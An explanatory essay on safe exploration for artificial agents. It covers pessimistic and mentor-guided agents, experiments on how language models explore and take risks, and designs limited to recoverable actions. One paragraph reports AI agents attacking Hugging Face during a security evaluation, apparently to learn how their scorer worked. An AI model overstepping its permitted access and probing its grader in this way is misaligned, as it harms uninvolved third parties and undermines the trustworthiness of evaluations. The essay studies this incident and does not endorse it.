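An agent that cannot explore safely by itself could let a mentor explore for it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor whenever it explores, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a board of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed over control on 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own judgement, it may still walk into a trap that it has wrongly concluded is harmless.

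In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a pessimistic agent. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds with a probability for each. It selects the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, then values each plan by its worst result in any of them. Peter Sunehag and Hutter had earlier designed an optimistic agent that values each plan by its best result instead.

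In an invented example, a familiar action is worth 0.4 in every world, on a scale from 0 to 1. A new action is worth 0.8 in a world the agent thinks 90% likely, 0.5 in one it thinks 8% likely and 0 in one it thinks 2% likely. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent considers the first two worlds, values the new action at 0.5, the worse of the two outcomes, and takes it. With β at 99%, it also considers the third world, values the new action at 0 and stays with the familiar one. The optimistic agent values the new action at 0.8 and takes it.

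The pessimistic agent also decides at each step whether to ask for help. It draws one guess about the world and one about how the mentor behaves, then calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were right. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

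Cohen and Hutter proved that such an agent, if it is pessimistic enough, will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody tells it which events are bad. Among the worlds it considers possible is one that matches the real world exactly until the new event happens, after which all rewards are zero. No past observation can count against this world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent continues to take it into account and avoids the event. The proof is almost a mirror image of the one about the red button, in which an agent that must become optimal everywhere keeps seeking very high rewards because it cannot rule them out.

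The price is high:

- The agent treats good and bad novelties alike. It would avoid being the first to use a new vaccine as much as the first to release a new virus, unless its mentor went first.
- Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that the agent will eventually do at least as well as its mentor, and they set no limit on how long this takes. The agent can do better, for example by learning to prefer the higher-paying side when the mentor chooses by tossing a coin.
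- The mentor must be someone who would not cause the catastrophe. A mentor who explores carelessly passes the danger on.
- Nobody can compute the agent's beliefs except in very simple cases, so a practical version would need approximations whose safety is unproven.

The required pessimism can also be extreme. The chance that the agent causes a given new event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent gives the true world at the outset, and c is the probability it gives the version with the hell, as a fraction of w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, then keeping this limit at 1% means that 1 − β can be no more than one in a hundred billion. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make many choices first, so that the agent starts with a much higher probability on the truth.

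### How language models explore

Many of today's artificial agents run on large language models, which learn mostly from text and have no built-in exploration formula like UCB1. Researchers have therefore had to test whether they explore. *CogBench* tested 35 early models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Almost all of the best-known ones outscored people on the Horizon Task, but they did it by exploiting what they already knew, and they explored less than people did. A good score on a bandit task is therefore poor evidence of exploration. In the balloon task, each model either took no risk at all or risked everything.

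In early 2025, *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* reported that most models explored no better than a program that chose at random, though models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering did better in some tests. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), most models explored worse than people in an open-ended task, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 outperformed people and gave more weight to uncertainty than the human players or any other model. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested people and three families of commercial models on two bandit tasks. In Gershman's two-machine game, models with reasoning switched on showed about as much directed exploration as people. In a 300-play game with four machines whose payouts drifted, they fell short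 of people, who had lower regret than all the models and the standard bandit algorithms.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often settled early on a worse option unless prompted to explore.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes models that hardly explored. Offered two equally good options, people divided their choices about evenly, while DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 almost always began with the first option on the list and stayed with it. At their least random settings, the models switched after a loss only 3% to 9% of the time. They had no reason to think the first option safer, so this was not caution, and the same habit would keep a model on a harmful first choice.

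*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested gathering evidence separately from using it. Players pressed four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others half the time, and after 2 to 15 presses had to name the odd one out. The presses carried no reward or risk. A perfect player would succeed in 68% of games, people succeeded in about 61%, and the best models did about as well as people. But every model chose its presses less well than people did, and extended reasoning improved these choices much less than it improved the models' conclusions. The best method was to keep pressing the button most likely to be the odd one, so a bonus for little-tried buttons would have been the wrong rule in this game. The result shows a general weakness in how the models gathered information.

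Language models' attitudes to ambiguity and risk are extreme in some tests and unstable in others. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave small open models a choice between betting on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and betting on one with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. When the researchers pushed the models towards sadness, two of them moved closer to indifference. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some models were more risk-averse than people and others, including Claude and DeepSeek, were strongly risk-seeking. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), replacing a numerical probability with words that meant the same could change a model's choice, so a designer who wants a cautious agent cannot rely on the model's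 existing attitude to risk.

AI companies have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may explore differently. Developers also have a practical reason to make them explore more. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents rewarded in training for covering more of their environment did better when they could look around before starting a task, while agents trained only on the tasks often did worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on bandits gave models skills that carried over to games six times as long. It therefore looks like training can teach language models to explore. But a reward for covering an environment does not distinguish safe new states from dangerous ones, the problem Moldovan and Abbeel raised about bonuses for rarely visited states.

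Language models weaken one of the objections from biology. A program in a grid world starts with no knowledge of what is dangerous, whereas a language model has learned from text that includes many warnings from people who survived a hazard or saw others die from it. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that such knowledge helps with exploration, since models were good at suggesting promising candidates from large sets of meaningful options. But the bandits it tested had no fatal options, so the results don't show whether models would be as good at leaving those out.

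Events outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, they seemed mainly driven to learn how their automatic scorer worked. This does not demonstrate an uncertainty bonus. The information could have helped the agents pass, so agents pursuing only a high score would have sought it too. To show a bonus, a researcher would have to hold the expected payoff constant and vary only the uncertainty, as the Horizon Task does. The incident is better evidence for the point about who bears the harm, because the agents' search for information harmed a company that had no part in the test.

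### Optimism where the way back is known

Some designs keep optimism but limit where it applies. Cohen and colleagues list several, including agents that take only actions from which they can probably return, agents that enter only states similar to familiar ones, and agents that practise in simulation. The safe optimisation rule from the gambling experiments belongs to the same family. In general form, the agent works in two steps:

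1. Keep only the actions whose chance of leaving a way back is high enough, on a pessimistic estimate.
2. Among those, choose the one with the highest optimistic score.

The order matters because a single bonus for uncertainty would attract the agent most strongly to places where it knows least about the danger. Separating the steps lets the agent be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about harm, like Shen and Dayan's mouse. The usual argument for optimism holds within the permitted actions.

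An agent needs a very high chance of being able to return, measured over all its trips combined. If it accepts a 1% risk of no return on each of 100 trips, it has only a 37% chance of returning from all of them. A designer could instead cap the agent's total risk at, say, 1% and subtract the risk of each doubtful trip from what remains. Over 100 such trips, that allows an average risk of about one in 10,000 per trip, and the agent would still need trustworthy estimates of risks that small. It makes too few trips to estimate them itself, so the estimates must come from engineers, simulations or the records of others.

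"Recoverable" must also mean that the people and things the agent affects can recover. A robot that knocks over a lamp and starts a fire may return safely to its charging station, and restoring a program from a backup does not unsend its emails or give an investor her money back. Some losses also show up late, and several steps that are each reversible can together have an irreversible result. Letting one copy of the agent go first, and waiting before the others follow, helps with delayed harm in the same way that a rat's pause after a nibble does, provided that one failure is small enough to bear and the wait is long enough.

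Limits of this kind make an agent miss good options, just as the safe optimisation rule misses better options that lie beyond a strip of bad ones. The proof about the red button implies that an agent that never crosses such a strip cannot be sure of becoming optimal. Giving up that assurance is reasonable for an agent whose mistakes could be irreversible for other people.

Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to bringing up a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that she can break an arm but not her neck, and they step back as she learns to judge reliably what is too dangerous to try. Engineers can already build similarly protected environments for artificial agents, but they lack a good way to tell when an agent is ready to leave one, because a clean record in a setting where mistakes are recoverable is weak evidence of how the agent will behave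 when a mistake could be irreversible.
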